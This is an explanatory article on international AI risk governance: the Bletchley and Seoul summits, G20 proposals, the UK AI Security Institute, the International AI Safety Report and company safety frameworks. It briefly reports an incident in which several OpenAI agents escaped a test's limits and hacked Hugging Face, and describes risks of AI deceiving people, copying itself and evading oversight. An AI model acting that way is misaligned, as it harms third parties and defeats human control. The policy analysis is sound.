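# International forums for AI risk: the AI summits begun at Bletchley Park and proposals for a G20 body

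## Why governments meet about AI risk, and what a forum can do

International forums on AI risk are meetings at which governments, often with companies and researchers, try to agree on how to manage cross-border dangers from artificial intelligence. The best known is the series of AI summits that the United Kingdom began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the governments present issued a joint declaration on AI safety. Later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The G20, whose members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, has also worked on AI. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy group, wants the G20 to go further and set up a standing body, which it describes in its memo *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*.

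Two overlapping terms recur in these discussions. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code on request. Frontier AI, which some sources call "advanced AI", means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, but its exact definition varies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines it as the models trained with the most computing power yet, which may threaten national security. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, also include specialised systems that match or exceed the most powerful of the day. A leading chatbot is both generative and frontier AI, whereas a cheap voice-cloning program is generative AI but far from the frontier. The difference affects who needs to take part in international talks. Belfield estimates that international rules for frontier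 AI can focus on five to ten very large companies, but many people can run a small generative model.

### Why national rules fall short

AI can cause harm across several countries, with each government able to provide only part of the remedy. Suppose a company in one country trains a voice-cloning model and publishes it for anyone to download. A firm in a second country offers the model as a cheap online service, and a gang uses it to phone pensioners in a third country, imitating their grandchildren's voices. Police in the third country have evidence but no power over the server. The second country could shut the server down, but it has no victims and perhaps no law against the service. The developer's government could have demanded safeguards before release, but nobody can recall the model once thousands of people have copied it.

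SCSP argues that domestic governance cannot work if the people it targets can operate from outside the state's jurisdiction. The group still treats domestic rules as the foundation and would leave national regulators to implement any international standard.

Those national rules can also diverge. In September 2024, Belfield wrote that regulation of frontier AI was government policy in the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom. By the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the Trump administration had adopted a voluntary approach focused on security and adoption, while the EU had postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. The same developer may therefore face a legal duty in one country and a voluntary request in another, and either can change when the government does.

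How serious this is depends on the danger. Belfield argues that training a frontier model takes huge data centres and scarce chips, so the few governments with companies that can do it on their territory could do a good deal by themselves. This assumes that progress will keep coming largely from more computing power, and Belfield grants that major improvements in algorithms would weaken the argument. No similarly small group of governments could do as much about the misuse of small, downloadable models.

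### Three kinds of risk

SCSP sorts the cross-border problems of generative AI into three kinds, which differ mainly in how far governments want the same thing.

Non-state misuse is harmful use of AI by criminals, terrorists or other non-government actors. SCSP's examples range from fraud to bioterrorism. It expects broad agreement among governments on this risk, because such acts harm every country.

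Societal harm is damage to people or groups from the ordinary use or abuse of AI, such as discrimination by a hiring system or fake sexual images of real people. SCSP thinks governments generally agree on the need to prevent such harm, and cites the wide acceptance of the international convention against racial discrimination. It concedes that states interpret that aim differently. The convention is fairly weak evidence of agreement on AI, because two governments can sign it and still disagree about whether a given algorithm is biased or whether anyone should have to fix it.

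A sovereignty dispute is a complaint by one state that someone abroad used AI to interfere in its affairs, for example through a covert influence campaign before an election or through AI-assisted surveillance. The accused and the accuser may both be members of the forum. SCSP therefore asks only for a place to discuss such cases and, over time, to develop norms, including on what counts as legitimate speech when AI has amplified it.

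SCSP would handle all three kinds in one body because they are hard to separate. States have used non-state actors for their own ends online, so a case that begins as a crime can become a dispute between governments. But none of the three kinds covers loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot easily stop it. Belfield includes loss of control among the things that government testers of frontier AI should examine.

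### From a single summit to a treaty organisation

Governments can cooperate on problems like these through many kinds of arrangements. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011) orders them roughly by formality, from unspoken norms to the European Union, which has central enforcement. Three points on that range matter most for AI.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What binds members | Time to create | Example |
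|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off summit | The host chooses guests and topics; those present agree on a text | Reputation only | Months | The Bletchley Park summit of 2023, taken by itself |
| Standing forum | Member governments, often by consensus | Soft law | A year or two, if a crisis gives the push | The G20 |
| Treaty organisation | Member states under the treaty's rules, with a permanent staff | International law | Years or decades | The World Trade Organization |

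Soft law consists of agreed standards and promises that carry political weight but no legal obligation. A forum is a standing or recurring meeting of governments, and sometimes companies, that cannot legally bind its members. The AI summits qualify as a forum because they recur, but Vabulas and Snidal would not call a mere series of conferences an organisation, since participants attend as guests, not members. Velasco and colleagues describe the summits as an improvised sequence that depends heavily on each host's ability to organise a complicated event quickly.

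The times in the table are rough. Seoul followed Bletchley by six months. The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, after the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998. Treaty organisations take the longest to set up. Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would monitor national regimes, backed by an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that comply, but warns that building such institutions may take years or decades. The international regime for nuclear energy took decades to build.

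Nuclear history also suggests that time is not the main obstacle. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear governance. Several discuss at length the Baruch Plan, a US proposal after the Second World War to give an international body control of fissionable raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The same study argues that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep more countries from acquiring the weapons. AI has no settled equivalent of that shared interest. Another study is more hopeful, arguing that a sudden technological shock can briefly win respect for proposals that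 would normally look naive, though most of them still fail.

SCSP chose soft law for FAIRR because treaties are hard to ratify, particularly in the United States, and many people distrust international institutions. Vabulas and Snidal add that governments in general like informal agreements because they give up less autonomy, can change course more easily, keep more control over who learns what, and spend less effort on negotiation. A state with a record of breaking non-binding promises will still find its next negotiation harder.

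Informality also has drawbacks. An informal body may not be equipped to handle complicated problems, and a rotating host usually wants more say over the agenda than a permanent staff would have. Powerful states can use a small club to settle matters among themselves and then present everyone else with the result. Some governments may favour an informal body because it keeps a stronger one from being created. Informal bodies can also last for decades. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a set of trade rules without a secretariat of its own, ran for 47 years before the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

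Governments have come to prefer informal organisations. In *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, Manulak and Snidal count a rise from 27 informal intergovernmental organisations in 1990 to more than 140, while formal ones increased only from 320 to 340. These figures measure popularity, and a body that requires little of its members will be popular whether or not it achieves much.

### Five jobs for a forum

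*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists eight functions for international AI bodies. Some, such as developing frontier AI or controlling the inputs to it, are well beyond a forum, but a forum could build consensus about risks, set safety standards, help states apply them and monitor compliance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) similarly lists scientific consensus, standards, auditing, and verifying and encouraging compliance. Neither list covers what happens after something goes wrong, which would be the first concern of the victim of the voice-cloning gang or a government that suspects foreign interference. Adding the response to such incidents gives a forum five jobs, which are a reasonable basis for judging any summit or institution in this field.

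Governments need a shared understanding of what AI systems can do before they can agree on how to respond. The summits produced the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI for this purpose, and the United Nations has committed to creating its own scientific panel. Pouget and Dennis, two researchers cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend that the UN panel cover benefits as well as risks so that more countries take an interest.

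**Setting standards.** A forum can write a standard without the power to impose it. According to Vabulas and Snidal, the Basel Committee, an informal body of banking supervisors, recommends standards and expects each national authority to adopt them through its own laws or procedures. SCSP intends the same division of labour for FAIRR.

A regular schedule of summits helps governments collect promises from AI companies. At Seoul, governments persuaded companies to promise to present their plans for managing risk at the next summit, in Paris. Velasco and colleagues credit this schedule with turning early discussion into firm commitments. However, it is easier for a company to keep a promise to present a plan than to follow the plan itself.

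A forum needs a way to check whether members did what they promised. Informal bodies usually use peer review, in which members publish an assessment of another member's rules and practice. SCSP expects this to work partly because investors will avoid countries with poor results.

**Handling incidents** requires speed, a known contact in each government and some agreement about who does what. A summit can bring the right officials together, but it will almost certainly not be in session when an incident occurs.

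A single meeting can publish a report, endorse a standard or announce promises. The last two jobs need staff who work between meetings and keep track of what the previous host agreed, and the G20 has no such staff.

### How the G20 works

The G20's 19 member countries are Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Together with the EU and, since 2023, the African Union, they account for roughly 80 to 85% of the world's economic output. The G20 is attractive as a forum on AI because the United States and China are both members. It began as a meeting of finance ministers and became a summit of leaders in 2008, during the global financial crisis.

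The G20 has no charter, treaty or permanent secretariat. One member holds the presidency each year, in a rotation among five regional groups, and sets the agenda, invites guests and chairs the meetings. A "troika" of the previous, current and next presidencies is supposed to provide continuity. Finance ministers and central bank governors run one track of the work. Sherpas, who are the leaders' personal representatives, run the other, which includes digital policy.

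Bradlow's *The G20* describes how a proposal moves through the forum. The presidency writes an issues note for a working group of officials. The group's chair reports to the ministers' deputies, who try to narrow the disagreements before the ministers meet. If all the ministers agree, they issue a communiqué; otherwise, the minister chairing the meeting publishes a summary on his or her own authority. The results feed into the leaders' declaration at the annual summit. The process takes more than 100 meetings a year, and one determined member can block a joint text at any stage. The declaration is not binding, but Bradlow says countries usually carry out most of what they agreed.

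Twenty of the G20's 21 members answered a survey for the South African Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025). About 80% thought the current level of informality appropriate, but 35% judged the G20 ineffective at carrying out its earlier commitments, and fewer than half thought the troika had been effective in following up on them. Several members wanted stronger monitoring. Others objected that governments agree to commitments in the G20 because those commitments are not binding, and that closer monitoring would make agreement harder. Both arguments have merit, and FAIRR, with its combination of soft law and peer review, would face the same disagreement.

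The G20's reputation rests on its response to emergencies. The South African G20 Presidency reports that a large majority of members rank the responses to COVID-19 and the financial crisis as the group's greatest achievements. Bradlow agrees about the financial crisis but finds that the G20 fell short in the pandemic. His outside assessment deserves some weight, since the members were judging their own work. The G20 already had finance ministries and central banks at its core when it handled the financial crisis, so its success there is poor evidence that it could manage an AI emergency.

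The G20's work also depends heavily on who holds the chair. When the United States took over in December 2025, it announced three themes of its own and a return to economic growth as the core mission, according to the media note in G20 Research Group's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025). It then left South Africa, a founding member, off the invitation list for the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and added Poland, as The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) reported. South Africa would normally belong to this year's troika, so the host excluded one of the two countries meant to help it. The G20 lacks the procedure for such a step that an organisation with a charter would have. The rotation of the chair offers a limited remedy. The United Kingdom takes over in 2027, and Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit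 Snub* (2026) reports that South Africa is already in talks with it.

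## The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023

The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of AI. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and a group of companies supported a separate statement on testing AI models. The summit also led to a British testing institute and an international scientific report, both of which still exist.

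### How the summit came about

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023, just before meeting President Biden in Washington. In May, Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and discussed AI with the other G7 leaders in Hiroshima. Dozens of experts had then warned that AI might endanger humanity in the way pandemics and nuclear weapons do. The UK government said in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* that leaving the EU allowed the country to act more quickly.

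The plans became more modest over the summer. In June, ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported hopes for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The summit created neither. A week before it opened, Sunak set out two smaller goals in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023): a first international statement on the nature of the risks, and an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate, because it could hardly write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

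The organisers limited the agenda to two risks of frontier AI: misuse, for example by someone planning a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), they had five objectives: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for continuing the talks, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research, and a demonstration of how safe development would let people benefit from AI.

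The organizers wanted a small meeting of around 100 participants from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reports that about 150 people attended. The guests included US Vice President Kamala Harris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk from the industry.

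### The dispute over inviting China

Sunak's government invited China when relations between the two countries were poor. AJ Bell's *China invited to Rishi Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* reported that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. Britain had also already barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network.

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked for China's invitation to be withdrawn. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports her argument that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person would expect it to abide by anything agreed at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the government's stance on China "smells of appeasement". Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had also pressed for a tougher line on Beijing, disagreed.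 He accepted that China might find out what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he did not want to shut it out before the conversation had begun. Sunak defended the invitation by arguing that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

China accepted its invitation, but British ministers were not certain its officials would come. The United States had just tightened controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China. A day later, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), President Xi Jinping presented a Global AI Governance Initiative that included opposition to such barriers.

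As a compromise, Britain invited Chinese officials to the first day of talks and kept the second for like-minded countries. China came and joined the declaration. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, judged that Sunak appeared to have withstood the controversy. But under this arrangement, China helped describe the risks and took no part in discussing who should test for them. Bletchley was a poor test of Truss's prediction that China would not keep its word, because the declaration contained very few commitments that any government could break.

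### What the Bletchley Declaration contains

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the 28 countries that attended. They include 15 of the G20's 19 member countries, all except Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African participants. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

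The governments dealt briefly with AI in everyday areas such as housing, employment and justice. They agreed that bias, privacy, fairness, transparency and the protection of human rights needed attention, but did not decide what anyone should do about them.

The Bletchley Declaration defined frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, and included certain narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. It said risks could come from deliberate misuse or from unintended problems in controlling a system and keeping it aligned with human intent. Its main concerns were cybersecurity, biotechnology and the possibility that frontier AI would amplify disinformation.

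The governments also recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak had pushed for the phrase "catastrophic harm" two weeks earlier, according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). Getting the United States and China to accept nearly the same words was a diplomatic success for the host, although the words did not commit any government to action.

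Unlike SCSP's list of three kinds of risk, the declaration covers loss of control, but it contains little about societal harm and nothing about one state using AI to interfere in another.

The governments agreed that companies building unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, through testing, evaluations and other suitable measures. They also encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. The declaration does not require companies to publish these plans and contains no penalty.

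The governments did not set a level of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, or decide who would make that judgement. A researcher quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* noted that participants had discussed how to set such thresholds without settling the question. The definition of frontier AI also changes whenever a better model appears, so a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 no longer does, although it is just as capable of harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes a similar objection made in July 2023 by Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who described "frontier model" as an undefinable, moving target that left existing models out of regulation.

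The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in the declaration, usually next to a promise to cooperate or act. They allowed governments with very different laws to agree on one text, but make it almost impossible to show that a government has failed to comply. The participants promised to build a shared scientific understanding, develop their own risk-based policies, support a research network and meet again in 2024. They made no arrangements for checking on one another or responding to an incident.

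### The second-day statement on safety testing

A smaller group of governments and companies met on 2 November. The governments were those of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the EU. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The group discussed who should test new models before their release. Until then only the developers had tested them, and Sunak objected that they were marking "their own homework".

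Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the agreement as non-binding. Its terms, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), were as follows:

- Developers are responsible for designing and carrying out safety tests and for finding technical ways to reduce the risks.
- Governments have an increasing role in seeing that outsiders also test the frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after release. These tests should cover national security, public safety and significant harm to society.
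- Governments plan to invest in their own ability to run tests, "depending on their circumstances".
- Governments plan to share the results with other countries where the model will be available, if they can do so safely and appropriately.
- Governments will also work on common testing methods, exchanges of staff and, "in due course", shared standards.

The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving only the companies to judge safety, which is a fair description of the principle. But the companies did not promise in this text to hand over any model, to wait for a government's results or to cancel a release after a bad result. Companies made promises about their own conduct six months later in Seoul.

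The second term also gave the developer's home government the main role. Eight of the ten companies were American, so the United States would do most of the outside testing. Other governments were still responsible for protecting their citizens, but would depend on what the US government or the companies chose to share.

### The UK institute and its change of name

Britain's contribution to the testing plan was the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched on the same day. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that Britain had backed with £100 million and spent four months building. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would test new models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control. It already had partnerships with its American counterpart and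 with Singapore, and its first task was to prepare for the models due in 2024.

A Labour government changed the name and remit of the AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. The institute would study how AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems, commit fraud or produce images of child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work on this with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The UK government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

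Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. But the government had promised work on bias in 2023 and abandoned it in 2025, which was a change, even if Hogarth may well have been right about what the staff did each day. One critic told The Independent, in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for the harms the institute was dropping. The AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), objected to a new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, which it took as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of frontier AI.

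The institute has nonetheless done much of what the 2023 statement called for. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, an opinion piece by Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Several other national institutes use its open-source testing software, Inspect. But the institute still has no legal power to make a company share a model, and giving it that power would require new legislation.

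That weakness became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The request did not violate the 2023 statement, which left each government to arrange testing of models built on its own territory.

Early access is also less useful if other developers catch up quickly. The AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that tests a closed model before release can therefore learn about a new capability early, but it may have less than half a year to prepare before criminals can download a model with similar abilities.

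On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors warn that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They consider it highly uncertain how far this will go. In response, Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He intends to pursue the subject during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

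### The International AI Safety Report

The other lasting result was a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which began as Sunak's proposal for an expert panel. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support the report, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) described the planned work as international, independent and inclusive.

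More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives technical feedback. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the independent experts had full discretion over the content.

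This differs from the IPCC, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio's team can work faster, and no single government can delete an unwelcome finding. But governments find it harder to dispute a text they have approved, and nominating an adviser does not create the same obligation. Since the declaration's aim was a shared understanding of the risks, that is a considerable drawback. A newer scientific panel at the United Nations covers some of the same ground.

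An interim report appeared in May 2024, before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025, before the Paris summit. Two short updates followed in October and November 2025, because AI was changing too fast for a yearly report. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit.

That edition covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks are emerging and how well the available safeguards work. It describes continued rapid improvement, especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The systems still made things up and remained hard to control, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. The report covers subjects from deepfakes to the job market,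 a broader range than the summit that commissioned it.

The report concluded that existing safeguard practices were not keeping up with the growth in capabilities, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The number of companies with a framework for managing risk more than doubled in 2025, but it was unclear in the November update how well the frameworks worked in practice, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. Counting such frameworks therefore gives little idea of how much safer the industry has become.

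The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. This probably helps keep governments that disagree about regulation cooperating, but it leaves each summit's host to decide what to do with the findings.

### Complaints about the agenda and the guest list

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter calling it a "missed opportunity". The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union federations from Britain, Europe and the United States. They complained that the event was closed and too concerned with speculation about remote "existential risks" from systems built by the same corporations that now wanted to shape the rules. In *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, Cantwell-Corn (2023) presented the letter's examples of people already suffering harm: workers fired by an algorithm,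 loan applicants judged by their postcode, and citizens under biometric surveillance.

Eleven organisations that attended the summit issued another protest after the declaration appeared. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the signatories, told Scientific American that the narrow focus on long-term harms might distract governments from the ways AI was already affecting people's rights. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who also attended, said the main discussions left out harm to the workers who label data for AI developers.

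The organisers had answered much of this in advance. They wrote that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but thought that existing international processes and national governments could best deal with them. The processes they named included the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. They believed a focused discussion required a small meeting. To hear from more people, they held four official events beforehand with British academic and industry bodies, as well as question-and-answer sessions on social media.

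The summit's choice of risks looks better now than it did to critics in 2023. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's science committee, cited the incident in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) when she asked ministers whether voluntary commitments from companies were still enough. Loss of control in that limited sense is no longer speculation, although the incident was far from the catastrophe that worried Sunak.

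The organisers were also right that a two-day meeting could not cover everything, and that other bodies were already working on discrimination and misinformation. But their argument depended on that work continuing, and Britain weakened that argument by removing bias from its own institute's remit.

The reply on participation was less convincing. Workshops before a summit let people send in their views, but governments still decide the text. Sunak was lobbying other countries over the declaration's wording in October, and the governments published it on the first day of the summit, so even the civil society groups at Bletchley had little chance to change it.

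## The Seoul summit of May 2024 and the promises made by companies

The second AI summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024. South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted it and held most of the meetings online, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Governments agreed on three texts, and sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises about managing severe risks. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Outsiders could check whether a company had kept that promise, but they could not check most of what governments and companies had agreed at Bletchley.

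### What the governments signed

On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an annex on cooperation in safety research. These were the same governments that had backed the statement on safety testing at Bletchley. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer Ministerial Statement. All three texts appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

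China signed none of them, although it had joined the Bletchley Declaration. Brazil did not sign either, while Mexico, which had not been at Bletchley, signed the Ministerial Statement. That statement therefore had the support of 14 of the G20's 19 member countries, only one fewer than the Bletchley Declaration, but not of China, the main competitor of the United States. The only Chinese signatory at the summit itself was the company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

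The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", a wider agenda than Bletchley's. They also noted the companies' commitments but did not take on any duty to check them.

The ministers were more specific. They named two abilities that could make a frontier model a severe risk: helping non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society on thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first agreement to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers had agreed only to prepare proposals, and the later summits did not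 produce common thresholds.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, clause by clause

Voluntary cooperation with companies was already faltering before the Seoul summit. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, although the published statement did not require it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, published during the Seoul summit, cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK institute this access.

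The Seoul commitments dealt mainly with what each company should do by itself. Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online collection of AI laws and policies. It has eight clauses, under which companies promise to do the following:

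- **I.** Assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- **II.** Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close each model is.
- **III.** Explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, including how they will protect unreleased model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model.
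- **IV.** Set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below it, they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
- **V.** Keep investing in their ability to do all this.
- **VI.** Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources inside the company.
- **VII.** Tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share further details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".
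- **VIII.** Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

Clause IV is the strongest because it describes when a company would have to give up a product. It depends, however, on thresholds that each company sets for itself under clause II, and the same company decides whether a model has reached them. Governments may advise on the thresholds, but nobody is responsible for checking the result, and there is no penalty.

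Companies can also change their approach as the science develops, provided they tell the public what they changed and why. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### Who published a framework

METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list of the signatories and their documents in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Four companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA) joined after the summit, bringing the total to 20. The hosts were still adding names days before the Paris meeting; the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update to the list on 7 February 2025.

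Twelve companies had published a framework by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of them came from the original sixteen: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two were Magic and NVIDIA. IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR doesn't count either as the promised document. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax had published nothing suitable.

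The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, checked each component of the promise in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. In February 2025 it concluded that most of the sixteen companies had failed to meet every component, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Its examples included Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks, and Mistral, which had not.

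xAI is the clearest case of a late company. It had a draft ready in February 2025 but took until August to publish the final version. The companies with no framework at all were not simply slow. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still counted twelve, and Mistral and Zhipu still had none in June 2026. Once the Paris date had passed, the commitments gave these companies no new date to meet.

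*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found a similar divide when it scored 16 companies on separate pledges they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, all scored at least 66%, while the other ten companies averaged about 41%. The association publishes technical guidance on such commitments, which may help its members, but they are also large companies under close public scrutiny, and the scores cannot be used to separate these explanations.

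### How specific the frameworks are

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. One researcher first assessed each section, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

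The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a second, more recent assessment that covers fewer companies. A panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The index covers six areas, including the quality of safety frameworks.

| Signatory | Score for framework, Stelling and colleagues | Grade for framework, Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
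|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not covered |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Amazon | 18% | Not covered |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not covered |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not covered |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Magic | 11% | Not covered |
| Naver | 10% | Not covered |
| Cohere | 8% | Not covered |
| Zhipu AI | No framework | D- |
| Mistral AI | No framework | F |

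The percentages look worse than they are because Stelling and colleagues chose an ambitious standard, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that nuclear operators developed over decades. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies have already written down. A company that copied the best provision on every point from its competitors would score 54%, three times the median. G42's third place deserves some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework.

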